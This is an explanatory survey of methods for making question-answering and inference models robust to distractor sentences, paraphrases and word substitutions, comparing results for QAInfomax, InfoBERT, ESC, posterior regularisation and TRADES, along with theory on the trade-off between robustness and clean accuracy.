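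Text variants gave the best result in every test. On SQuAD, they removed 2% of the errors on clean inputs, 4% on inputs with swapped words and 9% on inputs with homophones, so the gain was mostly in robustness. On TweetQA, they removed a larger share of errors on clean inputs than on noisy ones.

These results come from only 200 training examples, so they may be a poor guide to how FreeLB and SMART perform on a full dataset. The strength of the perturbation also matters a great deal. Cohen and colleagues separately tested their own embedding method on classifying bank customers' questions, and accuracy fell from 73% to 4% when they raised the limit on the change to each number in the embeddings from 0.0001 to 0.01. A setting that suits one model and task can ruin training on another, and poor settings might explain some of SMART's losses.

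## Do mutual-information and consistency objectives make a model more robust?

Adding a mutual-information or consistency term to the training loss raised F1 on AddSent by 2 to 6 points in experiments with BERT and RoBERTa. Clean F1 usually stayed the same or rose slightly, but it fell by 1.5 points with a consistency penalty on BERT-large. These terms need no new questions or passages. The main risk is that a model may learn to keep its answer even when the meaning of the text changes.

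Mutual-information and consistency objectives are both regularisers. A model that finds most answers by matching words soon has little left to learn from the ordinary loss. A regulariser adds a condition that word matching alone may not meet.

### What mutual information measures

Mutual information is a measure of how much knowing one variable tells about another. For variables *X* and *Y*, it is

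$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that *x* and *y* occur together, and *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*) is what that probability would be if the variables were unrelated. This is the KL divergence between the two distributions, so it is never negative, and it is zero when the variables are unrelated.

Suppose half the questions in a dataset begin with "who" and half with "when", and half the answers are people and half are dates. If every "who" question has a person as its answer and every "when" question has a date, two combinations of question word and answer type have a probability of 0.5 each, and the other two never occur. If the word and the type were unrelated, all four combinations would have a probability of 0.25. The mutual information is therefore 0.5 log(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.25) = log 2, or about 0.69. If the question word predicts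 the answer type only 90% of the time, the mutual information falls to about 0.37.

Calculating mutual information directly requires the probability of every combination of values, which is impossible to list when each variable is a vector of 768 numbers. Researchers can train a small network, called a discriminator, to distinguish real pairs of vectors from mixed-up pairs. The discriminator can do this when the vectors are strongly related, because the real pairs then look different from the mixed-up ones, but it does no better than chance when the vectors are unrelated.

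### Tying the answer to its context

In *QAInfomax*, Yeh and Chen (2019) use a discriminator to make a model's representation of the answer reflect more of the text. They argue that a model trained only to predict the answer's start and end positions can learn shortcuts, such as taking the few words after "river" whenever a question is about a river.

BERT turns every word of the question and passage into a vector. Two vectors from the same training example form a positive pair, while a negative pair combines vectors from two different examples. The discriminator *g* gives each pair a value between 0 and 1, which should be high for positive pairs and low for negative ones. Training maximises

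$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\log g(x,y)\right]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log(1-g(x,\bar y))\right]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log(1-g(\bar x,y))\right]$$

where E denotes an average and a bar marks a vector from a different example. If *g* is 0.9 for positive pairs and 0.2 for negative ones, *J* is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the discriminator gives every pair 0.5, *J* is about −1.39. BERT's weights change along with the discriminator's, so BERT learns to produce vectors that are easier to match with others from the same example.

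QAInfomax applies this objective through a local and a global constraint. The local constraint pairs one word of the correct answer with the other answer words and with up to five words on either side of the answer. In the passage about precipitation, it would pair "gravity" with nearby words such as "under". The global constraint averages the vectors of all the answer words into a summary and pairs it with every other word in the question and passage.

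The complete loss is

$$L=L_{\text{span}}-\gamma\left(\alpha J_{\text{local}}+\beta J_{\text{global}}\right)$$

where L_span is the ordinary loss on the answer's start and end. Yeh and Chen set α to 1, β to 0.5 and γ to 0.3. The discriminator plays no part after training, and the finished model chooses answers in the usual way.

### Why the objective does not measure information

Yeh and Chen present the cross-entropy objective *J* as a lower bound on mutual information. The bound is true but uninformative, because it would hold even for a useless discriminator. Each logarithm in *J* is of a number no greater than 1, so *J* is never positive, while mutual information is never negative.

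In the example with "who" and "when", the best possible discriminator assigns 2/3 to the matching combinations and 0 to the others. *J* is then about −0.95, which is a valid lower bound on the true mutual information of 0.69 but doesn't help estimate it.

Raising *J* can still guide training towards vectors that share more information, because the best achievable *J* is −1.39 when the variables are unrelated and −0.95 when they match perfectly. Yeh and Chen say they want to increase the information and don't need its exact value. They prefer this objective to a tighter bound because its upper limit of zero makes training more stable.

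A model could do well on the mutual-information term without getting better at telling the true answer from a distractor. Negative pairs usually come from passages about different subjects, so the discriminator may be able to recognise them by topic alone. That would be little help against an AddSent distractor, which has nearly the same topic as the question.

### Gains on distractors

The table shows Yeh and Chen's results for BERT-base, which they trained only on the original SQuAD data.

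| Training | Clean F1 | AddSent F1 | AddOneSent F1 | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 51.0 | 63.4 | 3.80 |
| Local constraint | not reported | 53.6 | 64.2 | 3.51 |
| Global constraint | not reported | 52.2 | 63.7 | 2.75 |
| Both | 88.6 | 54.5 | 64.9 | 2.72 |

The two constraints together removed 7.1% of the errors on AddSent and 4.1% on AddOneSent, but only 0.9% on clean questions. Better reading in general therefore cannot explain much of the gain on adversarial questions, although it could in Yang and colleagues' 2019 experiments with perturbed embeddings. AddSent's distractors still lowered the regularised model's F1 by 34 points, so the protection is weak.

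The local constraint alone accounted for 2.6 of the 3.5 points gained on AddSent and slowed training by 8%. Adding the global constraint gained another 0.9 points but increased the slowdown to 28%, because the program has to compare the answer with every word of the question and passage.

Yeh and Chen take the larger gain on AddSent as a sign that the model learned to ignore simple correlations. The scoring may also have contributed, because AddSent counts the worst result from several distractors for each question. A model that becomes steadier across those distractors gains on AddSent even if its average result improves less.

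These figures are all the best of at least three runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Yeh and Chen do report that the gains on both distractor tests were statistically significant. They did not test the model on reworded questions, so the experiment gives no evidence about oversensitivity.

### Keeping less of the exact wording

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, reduce one kind of mutual information and increase another. Their training objective is to maximise

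$$I(V;Y)-\beta n\sum_{i}I(V_i;X_i)+\alpha\sum_{k\in K}I(V_k;Z)$$

Here *X*ᵢ is the *i*-th of *n* input words, *V*ᵢ is its embedding, *V* is all the embeddings together, *Y* is the correct answer, and *Z* is a single vector that represents the whole input. *K* is the set of positions of the selected words. Maximising the first part amounts to minimising the ordinary loss.

The middle part limits how much information the embeddings carry about the exact input words. A representation that discards some details of wording should change less when someone replaces "television" with "TV", which means the same thing. Discarding too much would leave the model unable to answer questions, so the ordinary loss has to preserve the information the answer depends on.

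To calculate this part, Wang and colleagues assume that each embedding has random noise around it. In the simplest version, their estimate depends on the average squared distance between the embeddings of different words. Reducing the estimate pulls the embeddings together, so the same amount of noise would make them harder to tell apart.

Like the objective in QAInfomax, this estimate works better as a training signal than as a measurement. BERT's embedding layer does not actually add the noise. As long as different words have different embeddings, each embedding still identifies its word exactly, so moving the embeddings closer together removes no information.

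Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much performance can fall when someone alters the input. The limit tightens as the embeddings keep less information about the words, but it includes a constant that discarding information cannot reduce. The proof applies only if the alteration adds no words and moves each embedding by a limited distance, so it gives no guarantee against distractors.

The last part of the objective links the whole-input vector *Z* to words that are both useful and hard to attack. To find them, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding and ranks the words by gradient length. Words with very short gradients, such as punctuation and "the", probably contribute little to the answer. Those with very long gradients are risky to rely on because a small change to them could raise the loss sharply.

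For question answering, the program keeps the words between 75% and 95% of the way up this ranking, or about 20 words from an input of 100. A small network then learns to score *Z* higher when it is paired with these words than with the discarded ones. This is meant to make *Z* share more information with the selected words than with the rest.

### Why the two methods are compatible

QAInfomax maximises mutual information between the vectors of the answer and those of its context. Part of InfoBERT's objective minimises mutual information between each embedding and the exact word it came from. A model could do both, for example by losing the distinction between "television" and "TV" while still representing the answer in a way that reflects the whole passage. The part of InfoBERT's objective that maximises mutual information resembles QAInfomax's global constraint, since both link individual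 words to a summary.

The two aims would conflict only if the compression removed too much information. The model computes all its vectors from the input, so they can't share more information with one another than they retain about the input. If every word had the same embedding, the vectors would have no mutual information for QAInfomax to maximize.

### InfoBERT's results on question answering

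Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on SQuAD without distractors, with and without FreeLB's perturbations of the embeddings. The table gives F1.

| Training | Clean | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 72.9 | 80.6 |
| InfoBERT | 93.5 | 78.5 | 84.6 |
| FreeLB | 93.8 | 76.3 | 82.3 |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | 93.7 | 78.0 | 83.6 |

On its own, InfoBERT removed about 21% of the errors on both distractor tests but did not reduce errors on clean data. PQAT's perturbations removed 12% to 15% of RoBERTa-base's errors on the same distractor tests. The models differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but InfoBERT's gain is large for a method that adds no text to the training data.

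Wang and colleagues argue from their proof that combining InfoBERT with perturbed embeddings should increase robustness. On SQuAD, however, the combination scored 0.5 points lower than InfoBERT alone on AddSent and 1.0 point lower on AddOneSent. InfoBERT alone also took half the training time of methods like FreeLB.

Wang and colleagues had to tune β, the weight on compression, carefully. For question answering, they set it to 0.00005, a thousandth of the value for RoBERTa on inference tasks, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. When they made β larger, clean F1 began to fall. They suggest that a model needs more detail about individual words to mark an exact answer.

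The paper illustrates the choice of β with a graph of F1 on clean and adversarial questions, and the chosen value gave the best results on both. If the choice was based on AddSent or AddOneSent, the gains in the table are somewhat too high, because the model was selected partly on the data used to test it. The paper gives only one score per method, without the variation between runs.

It is also unclear which of the two added terms helped with question answering, because Wang and colleagues tested them separately only on inference tasks. The small β suggests that the selected words may matter more than compression for question answering, but a model usually predicts an answer span from the vectors of individual words rather than from *Z*. Linking *Z* to the selected words could therefore improve the answer only indirectly, through the network layers that produce all of these vectors.

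On the inference tasks, InfoBERT raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 3 points on examples that people wrote to fool models and by 23 to 27 points on examples in which a program had replaced words to fool RoBERTa.

### Penalising changes in the representation

A consistency penalty compares a model's response to an original input with its response to an altered version and adds the difference to the loss. Xu and colleagues use one in ESC, their 2022 method for reducing both oversensitivity and overstability. It works as follows:

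1. The program selects each word of the input with a probability of 10%.
2. For each selected word, it finds the four words with the most similar embeddings and replaces the word's embedding with their average.
3. It runs the original and altered inputs through BERT separately.
4. It picks three of BERT's layers at random and compares the outputs of self-attention, the operation by which each word's vector takes in information from the other words.

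If *C*ₗ and *C*′ₗ are these outputs in layer *l* for the original and altered inputs, and *S* is the set of three layers, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{span}}+\frac{1}{3}\sum_{l\in S}\lVert C_l-C'_l\rVert^2$$

ESC computes the ordinary loss, L_span, only on the original input, so unlike adversarial training on perturbed embeddings, it does not train the model to answer from the altered version. It also chooses the alterations without checking whether they would make the model answer incorrectly.

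Xu and colleagues tested versions that alter words only in the passage, only in the question, or in both. The table gives F1.

| Model and training | Clean | AddSent | AddOneSent | Para-Q | Adv-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary | 87.3 | 52.9 | 63.4 | 85.3 | 56.6 |
| Passage words altered | 88.4 | 55.2 | 65.5 | 85.8 | 59.6 |
| Question words altered | 87.4 | 54.4 | 65.0 | 86.2 | 65.5 |
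| Both altered | 88.5 | 57.0 | 67.1 | 86.3 | 60.8 |
| BERT-large, ordinary | 93.3 | 67.8 | 76.5 | 91.0 | 79.6 |
| Passage words altered | 92.9 | 69.9 | 78.3 | 91.3 | 79.3 |
| Question words altered | 92.3 | 69.1 | 76.1 | 91.3 | 78.0 |
| Both altered | 91.8 | 69.8 | 76.9 | 91.5 | 80.9 |

With BERT-base, altering both texts raised every score. It removed 9.4% of errors on clean data, 8.7% on AddSent and 10.1% on AddOneSent. These similar reductions are consistent with a general improvement in reading. Part of the gain on clean data may also come from a weak baseline, because Yeh and Chen's ordinary BERT-base had scored 88.5.

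Altering both the passage and the question raised BERT-large's score by 2.0 points on AddSent but lowered it by 1.5 on clean questions. Altering only the passage worked better, with almost the same gain on AddSent, a larger gain on AddOneSent, and a loss of only 0.4 points on clean questions. The size of the clean loss from altering both texts is uncertain, because F1 fell only from 93.3 to 93.2 on the original wordings of the 1,062 Para-Q questions, which also come from SQuAD.

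ESC did little to reduce oversensitivity in BERT-base. Altering both texts raised F1 by 0.9 points on the original wordings and 1.0 on the reworded questions, so the loss from rewording shrank only from 2.7 points to 2.6. Altering only the question reduced that loss more, to 1.8 points, and left F1 on the original wordings at 88.0.

The Adv-Q scores are less informative because the test has only 56 questions, which Xu and colleagues warn is too few to fully reflect a model's ability. When ESC altered both texts, BERT-base gained 4.2 points of F1 but only one more exact match, going from 29 to 30. BERT-large got 42 exact matches before and after.

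The penalty appears essential to the gain on distractors. When Xu and colleagues replaced the embeddings without penalising the resulting change, F1 on AddSent rose by only 0.1 points. They tried one to five similar words and chose four, and their graph shows that about four gave the best scores on the adversarial tests. As with InfoBERT, the tests may have influenced the settings.

### When the answer should change

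ESC might replace the embedding of "ABC" with an average that includes "NBC", then penalise BERT if its contextual representations change. This would probably make the model worse at detecting the substitutions that AddSent uses.

The AddSent scores rose anyway, possibly because ESC penalises only the output of self-attention. BERT then combines that output with the word's own vector, so later layers can still distinguish "ABC" from "NBC". The penalty may mainly teach the model to use the surrounding words better. But Xu and colleagues did not test pairs of questions that differ by one important word, so their results don't rule out the risk.

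A model can reduce a consistency penalty to zero by giving the same answer to every question. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained MedGemma-4B, a small model that answers questions about medical images, on pairs of questions with the same meaning, such as "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?" The loss was the KL divergence between the model's two predictions, averaged over both directions. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

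Sadanandan and Behzadan fixed this by adding the ordinary loss, computed on the correct answers for both wordings. On 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, the share of answers that flipped between wordings fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell by three questions, from 84.2% to 82.3%. On a second set of 250 questions, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

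QAInfomax, InfoBERT and ESC all keep the ordinary loss, so a complete collapse is unlikely. But the ordinary loss can preserve a distinction only if the model needs it to fit the training data. If a dataset rarely contains similar questions with different answers, a model can treat such questions as the same with little increase in its loss.

*Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) reports that reading-comprehension datasets commonly lack difficult examples of texts that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Its experiments suggest that models can in principle learn to handle such texts. Models trained on existing datasets struggled to do so, and the researchers give the lack of these examples as a main reason.

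Models were already overstable to changes in questions before anyone added a consistency penalty. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) reports that question-answering networks for images, tables and passages all ignored important question words. The network for images kept more than half its accuracy when the researchers deleted every question word except "color". *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) searches for changes to a question's meaning that leave a reading-comprehension model's answer the same but make the model more confident in it.

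### The trade-off in experiments

Training a model to keep its prediction when words are replaced with synonyms can make it do the same with antonyms. *Balanced Adversarial Training* tests this on natural language inference with a method that randomly replaces words with near neighbours in embedding space during training. An attack with synonyms succeeds if it changes the model's prediction. An attack with antonyms replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the prediction stays the same. The table shows averages over three runs, in per cent. The last two columns give the attacks' success rates, so lower values are better there.

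| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT, synonym replacement | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT, balanced training | 84.0 | 26.7 | 35.5 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa, synonym replacement | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, balanced training | 87.2 | 27.3 | 38.7 |

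Synonym replacement made both models much less oversensitive but more overstable. BERT's clean accuracy barely changed, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the increase in overstability.

The balanced method gives the model examples of both kinds and adds a term to the ordinary loss:

$$\alpha\,d(x,x_{\text{syn}})+\beta\max\left(0,\,m-d(x,x_{\text{ant}})\right)$$

where *d* is the distance between two representations. The first part pulls the original input *x* towards a version with synonyms. The second pushes it away from a version with an antonym until they are at least *m* apart. This reduced both kinds of successful attack, although synonym replacement alone gave much better protection against synonyms. The training and test antonyms both came from WordNet-style substitutions, so the gain may be smaller for changes in meaning that don't use a direct opposite.

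Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, found signs of the same trade-off in reading comprehension. They trained models on questions and answer sentences with synonyms substituted for some words, on passages with AddSent distractors and unanswerable questions, or on both sets together with original SQuAD examples. The table gives F1 for BERT-base and Mnemonic Reader. The distractor test contains only questions that have an answer.

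| Model and training | Clean | Distractors | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original examples | 82.7 | 48.8 | 73.1 |
| BERT, synonyms only | not reported | 48.8 | 79.9 |
| BERT, distractors and unanswerable questions only | not reported | 77.8 | 26.4 |
| BERT, all examples | 79.0 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Mnemonic Reader, original examples | 76.5 | 41.9 | 67.0 |
| Mnemonic Reader, synonyms only | not reported | 35.5 | 69.1 |
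| Mnemonic Reader, distractors and unanswerable questions only | not reported | 69.9 | 52.0 |
| Mnemonic Reader, all examples | 69.3 | 69.0 | 63.6 |

Training on synonyms lowered the score on distractors by 6.4 points for Mnemonic Reader and by 4.5 points for R-Net, another reading network. BERT's F1 did not change. Zhou and colleagues claim that fixing one fault worsens the other, but in this direction the results support that claim only for the two older networks.

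When BERT was trained only on passages with distractors and unanswerable questions, its score on questions with synonyms fell from 73.1 to 26.4. A shortcut may explain much of this drop. In that training data, every answerable question comes with a passage containing an added sentence, so a model can learn to abstain whenever there is no such sentence, as in the synonym test. Training on all the examples removes this cue, and BERT then improved on both altered tests, though its clean F1 fell by 3.7 points.

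### Using a dictionary to decide which changes matter

Zhou and colleagues compare the question with the sentence containing each possible answer, so that their method doesn't treat all changes alike. It uses WordNet and ConceptNet, two databases of word relations, to look for names, numbers and other words that match or conflict. For example, a question might ask for the largest American city in the 1780s when a sentence in the passage gives the largest American city since the 1790s. The country matches, but the decades conflict.

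The program gives a matching pair a value of 1 and a conflicting pair a value of −1, then averages them with learned weights. A separate small network compares the verbs. If *p*(*y* | *x*) is the model's original probability for answer *y*, the adjusted probability is

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(C\sum_l \lambda_l f_l(x,y)\right)}{Z}$$

where each *f* is the result of one comparison, λ is its weight, *C* controls the overall strength, and *Z* here makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two answers each have a probability of 0.5, and the exponent is 1 for the correct answer and −1 for the distractor. The adjustment multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e², or about 7.4, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.88.

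During training, the model learns partly from the correct answer and partly by matching its predictions to *q*. This method, called posterior regularisation, adjusts the model's predictions rather than limiting how much its representations can change. The trained model still applies the adjustment when answering new questions, so it needs the word databases then too.

When the training data included all the altered examples, adding these constraints raised BERT's clean F1 from 79.0 to 82.8, matching its score after ordinary training. It also raised F1 on distractors from 84.1 to 85.7 and on synonyms from 76.5 to 80.8. Mnemonic Reader also improved on all three tests, but its clean F1 of 72.8 was still 3.7 points below its score after ordinary training.

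The constraints also helped with alterations not in the training data. After training only on synonyms, BERT scored 77.2 F1 on distractors with the constraints and 48.8 without them. As with Wang and Bansal's extra inputs, this result needs caution because the attack relied on the same dictionary.

Finding the right words to compare is also difficult. Zhou and colleagues examined 100 errors and attributed 59 to language tools that had missed important words or failed to group the parts of a name or date. The databases gave the wrong relation in another 12.

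### Consistency objectives since 2025

Recent evidence on consistency objectives comes mostly from tasks other than marking an answer in a passage. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), a consistency loss did not help a small model that classifies users' requests. The larger of the reported effects was a drop in consistency from 66.5% to 58.8%, but that model was too inaccurate for the result to mean much. On a dataset where the model worked well, accuracy went from 91.56% to 90.92% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, both within normal variation. The researchers altered the requests by swapping, deleting or repeating words, which may have changed the meaning of some.

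Con-RAG's experiments with long answers are closer to reading comprehension. For these, *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* dropped the correctness reward it used for short answers and rewarded only agreement between answers to different wordings of a question. The researchers gave the model no correct answers and measured agreement by shared words and pairs of words.

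This reward does not prevent a model from giving the same vague answer to every wording. The researchers therefore added a small penalty, based on the KL divergence, for moving the model's word probabilities away from those of the original model. The original model's knowledge thus partly substitutes for the correct answers used in an ordinary loss.

The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on ELI5, a set of questions that call for explanations, and on Natural Questions with long answers. A larger model judged correctness and agreement. The agreement figures come from tests that used the same passages for every wording of a question.

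| Dataset and training | Correct | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ELI5, no fine-tuning | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| ELI5, fine-tuning on reference answers | 51.0 | 41.7 |
| ELI5, Con-RAG | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| Natural Questions, no fine-tuning | 61.0 | 68.2 |
| Natural Questions, fine-tuning on reference answers | 22.0 | 55.0 |
| Natural Questions, Con-RAG | 59.0 | 75.5 |

Agreement rose by about 7 points on both datasets, while correctness rose by 4 points on one and fell by 2 on the other. The test sets were probably small, so neither change in correctness is strong evidence. The model did not collapse into giving the same wrong answers across wordings. However, all the test wordings were meant to have the same meaning, so the tests could not show whether the model had become less likely to change its answer when a question's meaning changed.

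## What does robustness training cost in clean accuracy, and how certain are the differences?

In the main experiments on SQuAD, robustness training changed clean F1 by no more than 1.5 points. Adding distractors or reworded questions lowered it slightly, while perturbing embeddings raised it. F1 on altered questions rose by between 1 and more than 30 points. Many of these differences are uncertain because some test sets were small, most papers give one score per method, and the same model scored differently in different papers before any robustness training.

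The table shows how F1 changed when robustness training replaced ordinary training.

| Study | Training | Model | Altered test | Clean F1 | Altered F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Bansal | AddSentDiverse | BiDAF with ELMo | AddSent | −1.16 | +34.50 |
| Gan and Ng | Rewording from a paraphrase database | BERT | Para-Q | −0.12 | +0.99 |
| Gan and Ng | Rewording with passage phrases | BERT | Adv-Q | −0.51 | +10.67 |
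| Yang and colleagues, 2019 | Embedding perturbation | BERT-large | AddSent | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2021 | Embedding perturbation | RoBERTa-base | AddSent | +0.6 | +3.5 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2021 | PQAT | RoBERTa-base | AddSent | +0.8 | +5.0 |
| Yeh and Chen | QAInfomax | BERT-base | AddSent | +0.1 | +3.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | ESC | BERT-base | AddSent | +1.2 | +4.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | ESC | BERT-large | AddSent | −1.5 | +2.0 |

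The gains depend partly on how far the scores had fallen. Rewording had lowered BERT's score on Para-Q by only 3.15 points, so no method could have gained much there. On AddSent, AddSentDiverse recovered 82% of the gap between the clean and altered scores, while the other methods recovered between 8% and 16%. But AddSentDiverse had an advantage, because only its training data contained distractors like those in the test.

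### How common must altered questions be?

A method that lowers clean accuracy can still raise a system's overall score if enough of the questions it receives are altered. Let *p* be the share of altered questions, ℓ the loss on clean questions and *g* the gain on altered ones. The overall score changes by

$$p\,g-(1-p)\,\ell$$

which is positive when

$$p>\frac{\ell}{\ell+g}$$

For AddSentDiverse, the break-even share of passages containing such distractors is 1.16/(1.16 + 34.50), or about 3%. If 10% of passages contained them, the training would raise the overall score by 0.1 × 34.50 − 0.9 × 1.16, or 2.4 points. At that share, ESC would lower BERT-large's overall score by 1.15 points.

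The next table gives break-even shares for several results in which clean accuracy fell. Methods that raise clean accuracy have no break-even share, because they improve accuracy even if no question is altered.

| Training and model | Altered test | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| AddSentDiverse, BiDAF with ELMo | AddSent | 3% |
| AddSent, BiDAF with ELMo | AddSent | 2% |
| AddSent, BiDAF with ELMo | AddSentMod | 15% |
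| Passage phrases, BERT | Adv-Q | 5% |
| Passage phrases, DrQA | Adv-Q | 50% |
| Paraphrase database, BERT | Para-Q | 11% |
| Paraphrase database, DrQA | Para-Q | 41% |
| ESC on passage words only, BERT-large | AddSent | 16% |
| ESC on both texts, BERT-large | AddSent | 43% |
| ESC on both texts, BERT-large | AddOneSent | 79% |

These shares assume that the altered questions a system receives in use resemble the ones in the test. The two rows for AddSent training have the same model and clean loss, but the break-even share rose from 2% to 15% when the test used AddSentMod's slightly different distractors.

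The formula also omits alterations that a model handles worse after the training. Training with AddSentDiverse made RoBERTa worse on passages from which a program had removed the sentence containing the answer. A system that often receives such passages would therefore need to encounter more distractors for the training's gains to offset its losses.

It also weights all errors equally. If a wrong answer to an altered question does *w* times as much harm as one to an ordinary question, the break-even share becomes ℓ/(ℓ + *wg*). With *w* at 10, the share for ESC on BERT-large with AddSent falls from 43% to 7%. A weight that high might be appropriate where someone is deliberately planting false statements, but probably not where users are just phrasing their questions differently.

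### Giving up cues that usually work

According to Wang and Bansal, the answer to most SQuAD questions is in a sentence whose syntax resembles the question's. Ordinary training therefore rarely penalises a model for relying on that resemblance. A model that stops relying on it will resist distractors better but lose a cue that is usually right.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that giving up such cues can make a loss of clean accuracy unavoidable. In their example, each input belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the class 95% of the time. Many weak features are mostly random noise, but each leans very slightly towards the correct class.

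Suppose 10,000 weak features each have a mean of 0.03 in the correct direction and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it points to the correct class more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can change the mean to −0.03. The average then points to the wrong class just as reliably, while the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, hardly changes.

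If the strong feature is right with probability *p*, and a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When the strong feature is correct for 95% of inputs (*p* = 0.95), a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. An attacked input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier must get one of them wrong. Those clean inputs make up 5% of the data. A classifier that is wrong on only 1% of all inputs can be wrong on at most a fifth of them, so it can be right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs that look the same. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself.

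Word overlap in reading comprehension resembles the weak features, since it is useful on ordinary questions and a distractor can make it misleading. But the theorem also requires that attacked inputs look the same as clean inputs with different answers. AddSent does not meet this condition, because the sentence that supports the answer stays in the passage. People lost only 3.4 points on AddOneSent, so reading can be both accurate and robust.

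Tsipras and colleagues partly answer this by noting that models outscore people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle cues that people ignore. Removing those cues could lower a model's score even if people can do the task robustly. BERT did outscore people on SQuAD, although the human score is probably too low.

The theory also implies that a better robust feature should reduce the trade-off. If the strong feature is right 99% of the time instead of 95%, the limit on accuracy under attack in the example rises from 19% to 99%. Wang and Bansal's experiment is consistent with the theory. AddSentDiverse training lowered clean F1 by 1.16 points without dictionary information about synonyms and antonyms, but by only 0.13 points with it. The model may have relied less on word overlap because it had a better way to compare the question with the passage. The result supports this explanation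 but doesn't establish it, since it comes from one experiment and the difference is about a point.

### Treating different answers as the same

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the errors a classifier makes under attack into two parts:

$$\text{error under attack}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can push across its decision boundary, the line where its answer changes. The equation is true by definition, and it is useful because it separates a model's ordinary mistakes from its lack of robustness.

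One illustration of the trade-off uses numbers between 0 and 1, divided into narrow stripes that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no clean errors, but an attacker who can move each number by the width of a stripe can make all its answers wrong. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is useless, but it is more robust because it is wrong only half the time, with or without an attack.

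In this example the attacker changes the correct class as well as the input. In the min-max formula, this means S(x) contains inputs for which the original answer y is wrong. The same thing happens when an embedding perturbation is large enough to turn "ABC" into "NBC", or when a rewritten question asks for something else. It doesn't happen with valid distractors or checked paraphrases. The classifier that gives only one answer is like an overstable model that ignores the question.

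Gan and Ng's unchecked rewrites probably include some of these errors. SQuAD has about 88,000 training questions, so the 25,000 rewrites made up 22% of the enlarged set. If their answers changed as often as raters rejected rewrites for Para-Q, about 5% of the enlarged set would have the wrong answer. BERT lost only 0.12 points of clean F1 after training on rewrites from the paraphrase database, so either fewer answers changed or this much noise has little effect on BERT's clean accuracy.

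Zhang and colleagues also propose a training method, TRADES, that makes the balance between accuracy and robustness adjustable. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big)+\max_{X'}\phi\left(\frac{f(X)\,f(X')}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

where *Y* is the correct class, +1 or −1, and *f* is the model's score, whose sign gives its answer. *X*′ is a permitted alteration of the input *X*, and φ is a loss that is low when its argument is large and positive. The expression before the plus sign rewards correct answers. The one after it rewards giving the same answer to *X* and *X*′, whether or not that answer is correct. A large λ favours clean accuracy and a small one favours robustness.

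Most reading-comprehension methods have a similar setting, such as the share of altered examples in the training data, the size of the perturbation or the weight of a consistency penalty. Each row in the table of changes shows the result for one choice of setting. Wang and Bansal used 20% altered examples, and a smaller share might have reduced both the loss of clean accuracy and the gain in robustness. A lower weight on ESC's penalty might likewise have reduced the loss of clean accuracy on BERT-large. To compare two methods fairly, researchers would have to vary these settings and measure each method's robustness at the same clean score.

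### Too little data or too small a model

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that adversarial training can lower an image classifier's clean accuracy even when the model has enough capacity to fit both ordinary and altered images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network still classified every training image correctly, with and without an attack, but it generalized less well to new images. In reading comprehension, a small model might instead lose clean accuracy because it can't fit both the ordinary and the altered questions.

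They argue that robust solutions can be more complicated and therefore need more examples. They construct a task in which the correct output forms a staircase that is flat around each whole number and jumps midway between consecutive whole numbers. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and a straight line passes through the staircase at every whole number.

With only a few examples, ordinary training fits a straight line, which is right almost everywhere that matters. Adversarial training also requires the same output just to the left and right of each example, so the fitted curve bends into steps near the examples and goes wrong between them. With 40 examples, adversarial training did worse than ordinary training on clean inputs, but with 25,000 it did better.

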